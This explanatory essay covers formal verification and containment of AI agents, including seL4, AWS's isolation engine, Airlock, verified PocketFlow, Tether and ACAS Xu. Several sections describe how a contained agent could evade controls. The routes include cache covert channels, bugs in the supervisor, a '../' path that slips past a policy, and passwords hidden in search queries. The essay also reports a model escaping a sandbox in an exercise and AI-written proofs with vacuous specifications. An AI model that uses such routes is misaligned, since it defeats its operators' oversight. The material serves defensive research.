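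Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody recorded how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. The seL4 Foundation now keeps such a record for the seL4 kernel, and reports no functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is only one project, and the Foundation also promotes the kernel, but the code and proofs are public. The difference between the verified and unverified code is good evidence that the proofs made a difference.

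The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines but still do not cover every version of the kernel. In March 2026, Heiser was waiting for the confidentiality proof on 64-bit Arm processors, which phones and many cloud servers use. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces that Proofcraft, a verification company, has finished it. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, lists proofs of the compiled binary only for an older Arm design and 64-bit RISC-V, so users on 64-bit Arm still have to trust the compiler.

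The proofs also assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core, while a server may have dozens. Work continues on multicore versions and on the functions that control how much processor time each program gets. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody has yet proved that the kernel's top-level specification does everything the reference manual leads programmers to expect. The missing proofs include those for calls that wait for another program to act, and Sison reports that some of these are almost complete.

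### The assumptions underneath

The seL4 Foundation publishes a list of what its proofs assume, which makes the trusted base unusually easy to examine.

The proofs start from a kernel that is already in memory and in a consistent state. About 1,200 lines of unproved boot code have to bring it there, and if that code fails, the theorems do not describe the running system. Another 340 or so lines of unproved, handwritten assembly handle entry to and exit from the kernel and some direct control of hardware. The Foundation says that people have reviewed these parts thoroughly by hand.

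Trusting the processor is a much larger assumption. Heiser notes that Arm and RISC-V now have formal descriptions of their instruction sets, but that nothing guarantees actual chips conform to them. Radiation, overclocking or physical tampering can also make a sound chip malfunction. With most processors, the manufacturer also withholds the design from the assessor.

The proofs also assume that no other device reads or writes memory directly, or that any device that does so behaves properly. This matters for AI because network cards and the graphics processors that run models normally access memory directly. Hardware can restrict such devices, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes it into account. The Foundation therefore wants the drivers for these devices verified as well.

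### A hypervisor component built to be proved

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has brought the method into commercial cloud computing. Mulligan (2025) announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that isolates virtual machines on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. According to InfoQ (2026), it became generally available in June 2026.

AWS's existing hypervisor combined isolation with device drivers, business logic and other features, and it had not been designed to be proved correct. AWS engineers therefore moved the isolation functions into a separate component. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* traces this idea to the "separation kernel" that John Rushby described in 1981, which enforces isolation and leaves every other decision to other software. The old hypervisor still decides when to create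 a virtual machine and how to allocate resources, but it no longer has its former privileges. For any operation that touches a customer's memory, it must send a request to the engine, which checks the request before acting.

The specification is a set of contracts that define, for each request, what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. For example, a virtual processor that tries to switch itself on must already be running, so the engine returns an error code and changes nothing else. The proof shows that the program always finishes, never hits a runtime error and ends in a state that the contract allows.

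For confidentiality, AWS used a definition called noninterference. Call two states of the machine indistinguishable, written s ~ t, if everything an observer is allowed to see is the same in both. The engine preserves confidentiality if, for every step it can take,

s ~ t implies step(s) ~ step(t).

Amazon Science illustrates noninterference with two machines, each with one public and one private register. The public registers match, so an observer cannot tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 only if the private register holds a certain value. If the private values differ, the public registers may now differ too, which would reveal something about the secret to the observer. A proof of noninterference rules out every such step, except for disclosures that the specification permits.

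The proof had about 260,000 lines when Mulligan announced it and about 330,000 by 2026. It still covers only part of one component of the hypervisor, so AWS overstates the result in calling it the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proof, it covered the core requests for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility requests and part of the handling of memory faults and similar events. It did not yet cover the management of attached devices or the handling of interrupts. Those functions also affect isolation, because a virtual machine exchanges data with the outside world through its devices.

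AWS's proof also assumes that the hardware and the compiler for Rust, the engine's language, are correct, according to Saidi in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. It has no equivalent of seL4's check on the compiler's output. Mulligan says the results depend on "our modelling assumptions" being accurate, and Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* says that the proof rests on a written specification of the Graviton5 processor. AWS designs that processor, so its engineers should be well placed to write an accurate specification, but a customer has no independent way to compare the specification with the chip.

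Customers also have to take AWS's word for much of the rest. InfoQ (2026) reported in January that AWS would give customers access to the code and proofs for review. Saidi's announcement at general availability still described outside inspection as a plan. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, lists the assurance that AWS offers in the meantime:

- a technical white paper on the engine, open for public review;
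- a favourable review of the whole Nitro System by the security firm NCC Group, which dates from 2023 and so predates the engine's launch;
- contract terms that restrict what AWS's own staff can access.

A customer with only these documents must rely on the vendor's report that a proof exists. Publishing the proof would reduce that reliance more than publishing test results would, because readers could check the proof without trusting the people who wrote it. Amazon Science says an ordinary laptop could run the proof in half an hour when the proof was a quarter of a million lines long. An expert would need much longer to judge whether the specification expresses the right properties.

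Even a complete proof of isolation would not cover what an agent does with access its operator has granted. If the agent's virtual machine has a network connection, the agent can send anything over it, and controlling what it sends requires software that checks individual actions.

### How a sound proof can coexist with a leak

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors from several manufacturers. To save time, a modern processor starts on instructions before confirming that the program should run them and may use the data they need. If either condition fails, the processor discards the results, leaving the registers and memory apparently unchanged. But the discarded work can change the contents of the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. Cached data arrive sooner, so a program can obtain information about data it was never allowed to read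 by timing its own operations.

Every step of a noninterference proof can be correct while the actual machine leaks information through cache timing, because the proof may rely on a hardware model that omits caches and time. Two machine states that differ only in the contents of the cache have the same registers and memory, so a model without caches represents them as the same state. The model also has no clock that would let an observer tell them apart.

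Better testing against the chip's published specification would not necessarily reveal the problem either. Heiser explains that instruction sets deliberately define the result of each instruction but not its timing, so that manufacturers can make later chips faster. A processor can therefore compute every result correctly and still leak information through the time it takes. seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model captures all relevant information channels, but the seL4 Foundation says, "We know this not to be the case."

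A confined program can pass information to an accomplice on the same machine without exploiting a flaw like Spectre. Sison describes how one program's ordinary use of its own memory changes what is in a shared cache, which makes another program run faster or slower. This is a cache-based version of the covert channel that Lampson described in 1973. An AI agent with an accomplice could use it while obeying every rule about files and network addresses.

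### Time protection

Researchers at the University of New South Wales are trying to make it possible to prove that a kernel prevents leaks through timing. Their "time protection" requires the kernel either to divide each part of the processor that affects speed, so that each program has its own share, or to clear that part before another program runs. The time needed for clearing could itself carry a signal, so the kernel must then wait until a fixed moment to start the next program.

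Large outer caches can be divided, though this wastes some memory. The kernel has to clear the small caches and prediction tables inside each core because they cannot be divided. Researchers found that the x86 and Arm processors they examined lacked instructions for clearing many of these parts. Some processors also provided no way to switch them off, which left some timing channels impossible to close. Software can imitate clearing by filling a cache with other data, but proving that this works would require an accurate model of how the cache decides what to replace. Sison thinks such a model is too much to ask of manufacturers and would rather they add an instruction for clearing.

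The waiting time also depends on the manufacturer, because the kernel has to allow for the slowest possible switch between programs. Researchers had a full timing analysis of seL4 on an older Arm processor. According to Heiser, it became outdated when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take, and the group has redone it for open-source RISC-V processors. With ETH Zürich, the researchers have also built a RISC-V prototype with all the missing features. They can now work on a proof of time protection for hardware that meets these requirements, but they have not finished it, and anyone relying on it would need a processor that few people can buy.

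*The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that AWS never lets different customers' virtual machines share the inner caches or run threads on the same core. This prevents leaks through those parts as long as the scheduling software follows the rule, but virtual machines on one chip usually still share other things, such as the path to main memory. The most reliable option is to give the AI system a whole computer to itself, which costs more but doesn't depend on understanding how caches leak.

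### Signed measurements and Airlock

Someone who rents a distant computer must also find out whether it is running the proved software. Remote attestation is meant to let them check. When a protected virtual machine starts, trusted firmware computes a hash of its initial contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in them changes. On request, the platform returns this hash in a signed token, together with a fresh challenge to prevent reuse of an old token. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software they expected.

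A matching measurement identifies the software but does not show that it works correctly, since a filter with a planted flaw would also have a valid measurement. Attestation is therefore most useful alongside other evidence about the same code. Anyone can build a verified version of seL4 from public source and compute the expected measurement, but customers cannot do this for AWS's engine without its source code. The signature also depends on the chip and its firmware, so it gives no independent evidence that either is sound.

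*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation in a design for containing agents. The design runs on processors with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which hides a virtual machine's memory even from the hypervisor. The agent runs in one such virtual machine, and a supervising program runs in another. The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own, so all its file and network requests go to the supervising machine, which checks them against the user's policy, adds any passwords they need and records what happens. The design assumes that the agent has taken over its entire machine, including the kernel, and may be cooperating with the host computer's software.

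The token shows a verifier which software the supervising machine started with, which machine it is paired with, and that the agent's machine shares memory with no one else. In trials on 12 agent tasks, this arrangement raised the average completion time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Adding a tamper-proof log raised it to 95 seconds, mostly because each new encrypted web connection had to wait for an outside ledger to record it.

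Airlock takes the host's operating system and hypervisor out of the trusted base, but a good deal remains:

- the processor, its firmware and the changes that Airlock makes to that firmware;
- everything in the supervising machine, including a full Linux kernel, the policy engines and the code that answers the agent's requests;
- the user who chooses the policies, and the route by which policies and passwords arrive;
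- a verifier who knows the correct measurements and checks that each token is fresh;
- for the log, the outside ledger, which Microsoft runs.

The guarantee does not cover physical attacks, denial of service or misuse of services that the policy allows. Some timing and covert channels also remain, especially if the agent and the host cooperate. Abdollahi and colleagues had no commercial processor with the required features, so they used an emulator to check that the design worked and measured its speed on a board that imitates the missing hardware in software. The tests therefore lacked the physical isolation on which the whole guarantee depends.

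No one has proved the supervising machine's software correct either. By the paper's line counts, Airlock adds roughly 9,500 lines to the firmware and the supervising machine's programs, not counting its Linux drivers, which is about the size of seL4. By Heiser's rule of thumb, this code would contain 10 to 30 bugs, besides those in Linux. Most would probably have no effect on isolation, and the agent can reach this code only through two narrow channels. But an agent that found a serious bug could take over the supervising machine, including the policy and the passwords. Log entries that the outside ledger had already recorded would survive.

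### Searching for one kind of bug

Code that nobody is going to prove correct in full can instead be searched for particular kinds of mistake, which takes less work. Blain (2026), in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, proposes this for AI sandboxes, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model got out of one in an exercise where it had been told to try. Blain's tool, COBALT, finds arithmetic operations in C and C++ code and translates each into a formula. A solver called Z3 then looks for input values that would make the operation go wrong.

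Suppose a program reserves memory for n items of 16 bytes each and stores the total in a 32-bit number, which can hold values only up to 2^32 − 1. Larger values wrap round to small ones. If n is 2^28, the true total is 2^32 but the stored total is zero, so the program reserves far too little memory. The solver returns "sat", short for satisfiable, and a value of n that causes the error. If the programmer adds a check that n is at most 2^28 − 1, the total cannot exceed 2^32 − 16. The solver then returns "unsat", meaning that no input within the model can cause the overflow.

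Each COBALT search runs automatically with a one-minute limit, whereas the first seL4 proof took 11 person-years. COBALT found 11 instances of one arithmetic error in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library. A developer confirmed the report the same day, and the project merged a fix but did not confirm any effect on security.

A "sat" result may be a false alarm, because the formula represents a small piece of the program and a check elsewhere may block the dangerous input. Blain has not measured how often this happens. An "unsat" result rules out one error in one operation, as modelled, and the tool covers only a few classes of bug. The seL4 proof rules out whole classes of such errors throughout the verified code, because a kernel that always follows its specification cannot overrun its memory or crash. It also rules out logic errors that violate the specification without faulty arithmetic,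 such as granting a program access it should not have.

Blain argues that a search before deployment could have caught the flaw Mythos used. This holds only if the flaw was an arithmetic error of a type the tool covers, in source code the tool can read. Anthropic has not said what the flaw was, and Blain had no access to the sandbox's code.

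## An agent framework proved safe for every action the AI could request

Isolation software can keep an agent inside its machine, but it does not check how the agent uses the files, tools and connections its operator has granted. A separate mechanism has to do that. Ideally, it would determine in advance whether an AI is going to do harm, and intervene only if so.

No checker can do this for every program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, derive this from Alan Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program T and every input I, whether T eventually stops when it runs on I. Suppose that someone has nevertheless written a perfect harm checker, which always finishes and correctly reports whether a given program would harm people. The contradiction takes three steps:

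1. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then runs a routine that harms people.
2. The new program reaches the harmful routine only if T stops, so it does harm exactly when T stops on I.
3. Run the harm checker on the new program. Its answer reveals whether T stops on I. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, could run any program. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing one. They accept that approximate checkers are possible, but say the error rate would never quite reach zero.

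### Restricting an AI instead of predicting it

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a rebuttal within weeks, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that the theorem concerns a single procedure for all programs, while engineers need to know about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. These points are correct, but they don't help much with today's agents. Nobody can read a language model's weights well enough to prove much about its behaviour, and agents that write and run code do run arbitrary programs.

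Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. Their theorem rules out a container that meets this definition for every program, but not one that blocks all harmful actions and some harmless ones, which most operators would be happy to have. Checking whether a requested file is in an allowed folder takes a fraction of a second, regardless of which program made the request or whether that program would ever stop. The proof also assumes the program has a harmful routine to run, which a container may be able to withhold.

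Someone still has to find a set of actions that are acceptable whatever the AI intends and sufficient for useful work.

### An AI that may request anything

In *Containment Verification*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moon and Varshney (2026) turn this reply into a formal proof. They verify an agent framework, the software that takes a model's output and carries out the action it requests. They compare their approach to control rods that fall into a nuclear reactor under gravity when active control is lost, and so work whatever else has gone wrong.

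The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It represents the AI as a procedure with no body, only a declared return type, Action, whose values are requests such as "read file p" or "call tool t". Because the code specifies nothing else about the procedure, the verifier has to allow for every possible value, a technique known as "havoc". The proof therefore applies equally to an obedient model, a hijacked one and a random-number generator.

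Moon and Varshney describe the framework twice, each time as a state machine. The abstract machine is a short specification of safe behaviour. The concrete machine models how the framework operates, including details such as which part of the program is running. In either machine, an action a in state s produces a boundary event e and a new state s′. An event might be a file read, or "no effect" if the machine blocks the action. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a yes-or-no test that each step must pass.

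To connect the machines, the proof pairs concrete states with abstract states, and concrete events with abstract events. Three conditions must hold:

- R1: The two starting states form a pair.
- R2: Whenever two states form a pair and the concrete machine can take a step on some action, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action. The two events form a pair, and so do the two new states.
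- R3: If the abstract step passes the abstract policy, the matching concrete step passes the concrete policy.

The soundness theorem also assumes that the abstract machine satisfies its policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions. Dafny checks this assumption separately. It follows that the concrete machine satisfies its own policy at every step, whatever AI is attached to it.

The proof is by induction. Take any AI and any run of the concrete machine. By R1, the two machines start in paired states. Suppose they are still in paired states after k steps, and the concrete machine then takes a step on the AI's next action. By R2, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action that leaves the two machines in paired states after k + 1 steps. The whole concrete run therefore has an abstract counterpart with the same actions. The abstract machine is safe for every sequence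 of actions, so by R3 each step of the concrete run is safe too. The proof assumes nothing about the AI except that it requests actions, so it holds however capable the AI is.

### A file-reading agent, step by step

An example agent may read files in the folder /work/, call the tools "search" and "calculator", and take at most 20 steps. The abstract machine needs only a list of paths read, a list of tools called and a step count. The concrete machine also keeps a history and records whether the program has halted. At the start both lists are empty and the count is zero, which satisfies R1.

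The agent asks for /work/notes.txt. The concrete machine emits a read event and adds the path to its list, and the abstract machine can do the same. The notes contain a planted instruction to steal passwords, and the agent follows it by asking for /home/passwords.txt. The concrete machine emits "no effect" and leaves the list of paths unchanged, and the abstract machine matches this. The concrete machine treats a request for an "email" tool the same way, and at the limit of 20 it emits no more step events.

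Every recorded path is therefore always in the allowed folder, every recorded tool is on the allowed list, and the count never exceeds 20. These facts hold at the start because the lists are empty, and no later step can make them false because the machine records only permitted events.

But the final theorem in Moon and Varshney's paper requires only that each recorded path *start with* the name of the allowed folder. The path /work/../home/passwords.txt passes that test. Operating systems read ".." as an instruction to go up one folder, so the path leads to the password file in /home. Unless other code resolves the ".." first, the agent could read the forbidden file without contradicting the theorem, because the error would be in the policy rather than the proof.

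### What the PocketFlow proofs cost

Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a framework with about 100 lines of code. A PocketFlow program is a graph in which each node does one job, and a central loop moves from node to node along labelled edges. The verified version of this loop accepts four types of action and enforces the three rules from the example. Dafny compiles it into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled program recorded only permitted events.

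People usually write such proofs by hand, which is why the first seL4 proof took so much effort. Moon and Varshney instead had Claude models write the specification, the model of the framework and the proof, starting from a fixed template and repairing the proof when Dafny rejected it. They ran this process twice, under different conditions, on each of two test programs: a file-reading agent and an agent that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through a program. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

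That is very little by the standards of the field, though PocketFlow is about a hundredth the size of seL4. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried a large framework such as LangChain, or an interface with dozens of action types.

### A clause that is true of an empty list

An AI that writes both a specification and a proof could make the proof easier by specifying very little. If it can see the code, it might just describe what the code does, which the code would automatically satisfy. Moon and Varshney therefore used an "information barrier" that lets the AI deriving the safety property see the interface and the template but not the implementation. For comparison, they removed the barrier in one run of each test program.

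Every specification also had to pass three checks before the final proof attempt:

- Dafny must be able to parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
- The proof must fail when someone strips its central invariant, the statement that carries the induction from step to step, down to almost nothing. If a gutted proof still succeeds, the specification demands too little.
- The proof must fail when an AI inserts a plausible modelling mistake.

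These checks missed a flaw in one of the proofs for the document agent. The agent's sensitive action is opening a document, and it may open only documents on an approved list. The template had no field for documents. The closest field was a list of tool calls, with a clause requiring every call on it to be allowed. Behind the barrier, the AI recorded each opened document as a tool call, so the clause restricted which documents the agent could open. Without the barrier, the AI distinguished documents from tools and left the list empty. The clause was then vacuously true, meaning it held only because there were no tool calls to check, and the proof placed no restriction on documents. Both versions passed all three checks.

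The checks missed the problem because they altered only the proof's central invariant and never tested whether each safety clause applied to anything. A person reading the clause would probably have missed it too, because the clause was worded correctly and the error was in the model of the program. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each clause applies to something in at least one state the program can reach.

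The evidence for the barrier itself is thin because it comes from only two test programs. For the file-reading agent, whose actions matched the template, the AI that saw the code wrote a specification that was slightly more specific to the code, but not empty. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) provides better evidence. Models in that study wrote specifications for programs that contained mistakes, and sometimes the faulty program satisfied the specification. In over half of those cases, the specification had followed the code instead of the stated requirement. For GPT-5.5, the share was 82%.

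Empty specifications also occur in ordinary programming. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming problems in Dafny, using an earlier team's method. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions to one standard set. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition (a statement of what the result must be), so Dafny had checked little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. The example in the method's prompt had no postcondition either, so although the result shows how little "verified" can mean, it doesn't measure how well the model writes specifications. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification, but Vempaty and colleagues caution that postconditions without such a reference could still be meaningful. Their own system requires the reference, and 11% to 15% of its verified programs still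 failed hidden tests. A program meant to find the largest of 5, 3 and 7 can return 0 and be "verified" if the specification requires only a result of at least zero.

Other results are more encouraging. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) found that AI-written specifications matched the problem's intent in 97.4% of cases. Random testing caught two wrong specifications that an AI judge had passed. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), researchers inspected a sample of successful proofs by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from their originals. These were mostly textbook-style problems with a clear right answer. An operator's wishes about what an agent may do are usually vaguer, and even if AI-written policies matched them 97.4% of the time, about one policy in 38 would be wrong.

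### Effects outside the interface

The theorem covers the events in the formal model. It applies to the real system only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface and appears as an event, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Their trusted base also includes the policy, the pairing of the two machines, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that turns the AI model's raw output into a value of type Action.

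Effect exclusivity is easy to break. A node in a PocketFlow program bypasses the verified loop if it opens a file with an ordinary Python command, and so does a library that quietly connects to the internet. An agent can also bypass the interface by exploiting a bug in Python or the operating system. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that gave ordinary programs full control of the machine. It was disclosed in April 2026 after going unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, which would also remove many other routes to the outside.

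The paper ranks its own guarantee as "universal" and sandboxing as "empirical". These labels slightly favor the paper's approach. Its guarantee covers every request at one interface, but in practice it holds only if the sandbox and everything beneath it hold too. Some isolation software, such as seL4, also has proofs.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) takes a similar approach to skills, the packaged instructions and scripts that extend an agent. It also treats the model as an adversary that may do anything, and verifies only the code around it. According to the paper, testing should be enough for most skills, and formal proof would be worth the effort for the few that can make payments, change a database's structure or start new processes.

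### When one of the actions is "run any command"

Moon and Varshney concede that an interface with a general command line "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". The proof would still show that the agent ran only commands the policy allowed. But a single permitted command can start a script that reads, deletes or uploads anything it can access. Determining what a script will do from its text leads back to Turing's problem. This limitation matters because programming agents, which are among the most useful agents, spend much of their time running commands.

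*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, avoids this problem by running each command before checking it. Tether runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, traces every request the command makes to the kernel, and holds back its network traffic. It then translates these requests into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying or uploading, and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

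The policy also tracks where sensitive data has gone. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, which Tether allows. The agent then copies a confidential list of servers over the report, and Tether marks the report as sensitive. When the agent runs the original upload command again, Tether blocks it. A checker that looked at each command separately would have to treat the two identical uploads alike. Tether cannot observe what a program does with data in its own memory, so if a script reads file A and then writes file B, Tether treats B as containing A, which causes some false alarms.

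Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a proof assistant, so that users can prove statements about a policy, such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file". On two sets of recorded programming sessions, Tether stopped all the attacks in scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless sessions. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about data flow, and sessions that touch things Tether cannot trace, such as databases and background services, though Tether can detect and block these at the boundary. The translation from kernel requests to abstract actions has been tested but not proved correct, and an error there could let an attack through even if the policy is flawless.

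### Harm that travels through permitted actions

Neither proof covers what an agent writes. Moon and Varshney exclude deception, manipulation and false statements because judging them requires interpreting text, and their policies refer only to actions, events and system states. An agent confined to one folder and two tools can still give its user dangerous medical advice, or hide a security flaw in code that the user later installs.

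An agent can also get around rules about actions through the text it sends to a permitted tool. Moon and Varshney list theft of confidential data among the harms their method prevents, since the data has to cross the boundary somewhere. But their PocketFlow rule for tools checks only whether the tool is on the allowed list. An agent allowed to search the web could put a password in a search query, exposing it to the search company and anyone who can read its logs. A stricter policy could also restrict the search terms, but deciding which terms are harmless requires a filter that interprets language, and no proof of this kind is available for such a filter.

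The guarantee therefore holds at any level of capability, but it is easy to read too much into this. A more capable AI is still better at finding uses of permitted actions that the policy's writer never thought of.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Moon and Varshney present their work as a step towards a larger project. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful AI and that developers should have to provide quantitative guarantees. Their scheme has three parts:

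- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts a bound on the chance that it does not.

Each part comes in grades. World models range from none, through a trained black-box simulator, to models formally derived from the laws of physics. PocketFlow's verifier is a machine-checked proof, which is near the top of its scale, and its specification is a few rules about limited properties, which is near the middle. Its world model covers only the software, so it avoids most of the difficulty of world modelling. This is enough for a rule like "read only files in this folder", but a rule like "harm nobody" would need a model of what happens after the agent acts.

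In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody will have such a model soon. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

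Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They say a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps still holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1 in 10,000, that is 90% for 1,000 steps but 37% for 10,000, so long-running systems need extremely accurate models. They also argue that accurate models are possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must have one. That seems right, but a guarantee needs a model that people can check, and the AI's model might be as unreadable as its weights.

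Much of the dispute is about how ambitious the specification should be. A reader commenting on Dickson's post objects that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested synthesis machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which is a narrower goal than proving DNA harmless. A machine that rejects every sequence on a list needs no model of the human body, just as PocketFlow needs no theory of what makes a file dangerous. However, it doesn't protect against a pathogen that isn't on the list. Dickson's Mars figures matter less here, because an agent without a body acts entirely through software, which formal methods handle best.

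His point about identity applies even to narrow guarantees. The buyer has to know that the proof describes the machine they are getting. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the proof describes the system they are using. Remote attestation partly solves this problem by identifying the software that the machine started, but only for people who trust the chip.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic is equally dismissive of proofs about DNA, which he thinks would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, but does not accept it as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself, partly because people who built only verified tools would lose out to those who built general AI.

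The largest attempt to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice has since moved towards verified software. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, and Dalrymple was its first director. It aimed to show that AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would not fund its own specialised AI, because ordinary frontier models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall.

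He later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. By then the programme had redirected £18 million from training AI to building verification tools, and had made cybersecurity its first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, events had also disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from general release. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of modelling the world, so it does not prove Dickson right. But his main objection, which applies to a power grid, hardly applies to a target like a firewall.

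Ammann expects that as AI takes over writing proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit. The programme funds tools to help them, for instance by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. ARIA's 2026 call for proposals also invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to carry out adversarial evaluation.

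## Proofs about a neural network: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

Moon and Varshney's proof covers the container and holds whatever the AI inside it requests. This approach cannot work for a guard that is itself a trained network, such as a filter for dangerous chemistry, because a filter that might return any answer gives no protection. A proof about such a guard has to cover the network itself.

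Researchers have made the most progress on proofs about neural networks by studying ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Anyone with its networks can read every weight, but cannot tell from the weights why a network advises a left turn. Unusually, engineers can state the system's safety properties exactly, because they concern distances, angles and speeds. ACAS Xu is therefore a good test of whether verification can handle opacity that comes from training, since the networks are not secret and there is little doubt about what the system should do.

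### Forty-five small networks in place of a table

Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017) that ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. The table's size raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers, so developers built a prototype that replaced it with 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It produces a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (the aircraft can stay on course), a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical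 separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

The network has six layers, with 300 units in total, between the inputs and the scores. Each unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, sums the products, and adds a constant. If the result z is negative, the unit outputs zero. Otherwise it outputs z. Engineers call this function a ReLU and write it max(0, z).

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, whose inputs vary continuously, because a fault could lie between the tested points.

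One of their properties says that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Let R be the set of inputs that count as "directly ahead", with a permitted range for each number. Let c(x) be the "clear of conflict" score for input x, and let s₁(x) to s₄(x) be the scores for the four turns. The property is

for every x in R, min(s₁(x), s₂(x), s₃(x), s₄(x)) < c(x).

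A verifier searches R for an exception, an x for which c(x) is the lowest score or tied for lowest. If it finds one, engineers can examine that specific encounter. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in R.

### Bounds and case splits with two hidden units

A much smaller network is enough to show how the search works. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units, and its output y is their sum:

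h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method allows h₁ and h₂ to equal 1 at the same time. That is impossible, since h₁ equals 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and h₂ equals 1 only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

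Splitting the problem into cases solves this:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so y never exceeds 1, and the property holds.

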